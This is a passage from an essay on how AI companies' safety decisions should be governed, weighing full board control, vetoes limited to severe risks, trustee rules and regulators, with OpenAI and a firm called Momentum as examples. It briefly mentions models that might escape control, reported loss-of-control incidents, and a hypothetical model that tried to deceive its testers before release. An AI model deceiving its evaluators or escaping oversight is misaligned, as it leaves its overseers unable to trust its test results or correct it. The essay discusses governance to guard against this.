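| Authority | What controllers need to understand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The business, the technology and every kind of risk | Part-time controllers face too many decisions |
| Veto limited to severe risks | Whether a model could cause a disaster | Smaller harms go unchecked |
| Control split by type of risk | The risks assigned to them | The two sides may dispute who should decide |

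The earlier arithmetic mostly favoured a veto, and limiting the veto to severe risks gives controllers more time for each decision. For example, a committee with 200 hours a year to review 100 releases has two hours for each. If only five releases could cause severe harm and the committee reviews only those, it has 40 hours for each.

Somebody must still decide which five. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company could automatically send every model that reached the "High" threshold to its controllers, without leaving the choice to executives. But executives could still influence whether a model reached the threshold if they measured its capabilities themselves, which is a good reason to have an outside evaluator do it.

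OpenAI's structure already gives its nonprofit something like a veto over safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the company's restructuring, calls safety the narrow area in which the nonprofit kept full control. But even a well-designed veto may seldom be used, and the campaign sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is not supervising the company as closely as it should. This is hard to verify because the campaign has long criticised OpenAI and the committee's deliberations are confidential.

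It would be safer to give controllers the final decision, and use evaluators to reduce their mistakes, than to have outsiders decide questions of social impact and founders decide technical ones. Weiss's argument about skills might suggest that division, but founders would then judge whether a system might escape control, despite their financial interest in releasing it.

Momentum divides authority by subject. It says its directors oversee operations and finances but must refer every AI safety question to trustees with no financial ties to the company. The directors must adopt the trustees' decision unchanged, and the trustees must not consider the health of the business.

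That last rule protects the trustees from threats like the one in Weiss's example, where an investor wants a startup to leave out a safety feature. Momentum's trustees would have to ignore the threat and insist on the feature. An investor who knew this would have little reason to make the threat.

The rule does harm if the investor carries out the threat anyway. A trustee free to weigh the company's survival could give in when the product was valuable and closure was likely, but Momentum's trustees would have to insist on the feature even if closure were almost certain.

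Trustees who ignore the company's finances may also miss some dangers. A startup about to run out of cash has a reason to shorten its tests, so its bank balance affects whether trustees should believe its results. It would be better to let trustees study the finances as evidence about risk while forbidding them to trade safety for profit. The rule also leaves an important choice to the directors, who must recognise that a question is about AI safety before they refer it.

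Nyer's account dates from 2023 and does not describe any decision the trustees have made, so it shows how such a rule might work but not whether it does. Software for nonprofits is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Trustees at a leading AI laboratory would face much greater pressure to consider the company's survival, including from people who believed its survival made the world safer.

### Regulators instead of controllers?

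Better information would not have given OpenAI's directors another source of computing power in 2023, or stopped the staff from threatening to leave. Toner and McCauley concluded after that crisis that governments must regulate AI companies. Regulators do not need the support of a company's investors or employees, and they can apply the same rule to its rivals.

Regulators are even further from the work than trustees are, and need much of the same help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an AI developer's policy proposals, discusses whether private firms or the government should assess the models. It suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, government assessors might start sooner and be more independent. But they would have to compete with those laboratories for staff, and a government that wanted a national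 lead in AI might have its own reasons to approve a risky model.

American policy in late 2026 relies heavily on the companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light approach, which the president called "self-policing". State governments have been more forceful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

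A lawsuit can punish a company and discourage others, but it usually comes after the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would give a company's other obligations real consequences, though lawmakers would first have to turn that principle into a workable standard.

Controllers can act sooner than a court could, and on weaker evidence. They can also investigate a danger that no law mentions. Regulation could strengthen them, for example by giving them a right to see test results that executives could not revoke, or by protecting employees who report concerns to them. In the example, the law could require the company to disclose all 40 results and the missing 41st test. The controllers could then postpone Friday's release until someone found out why the model tried to deceive its testers.
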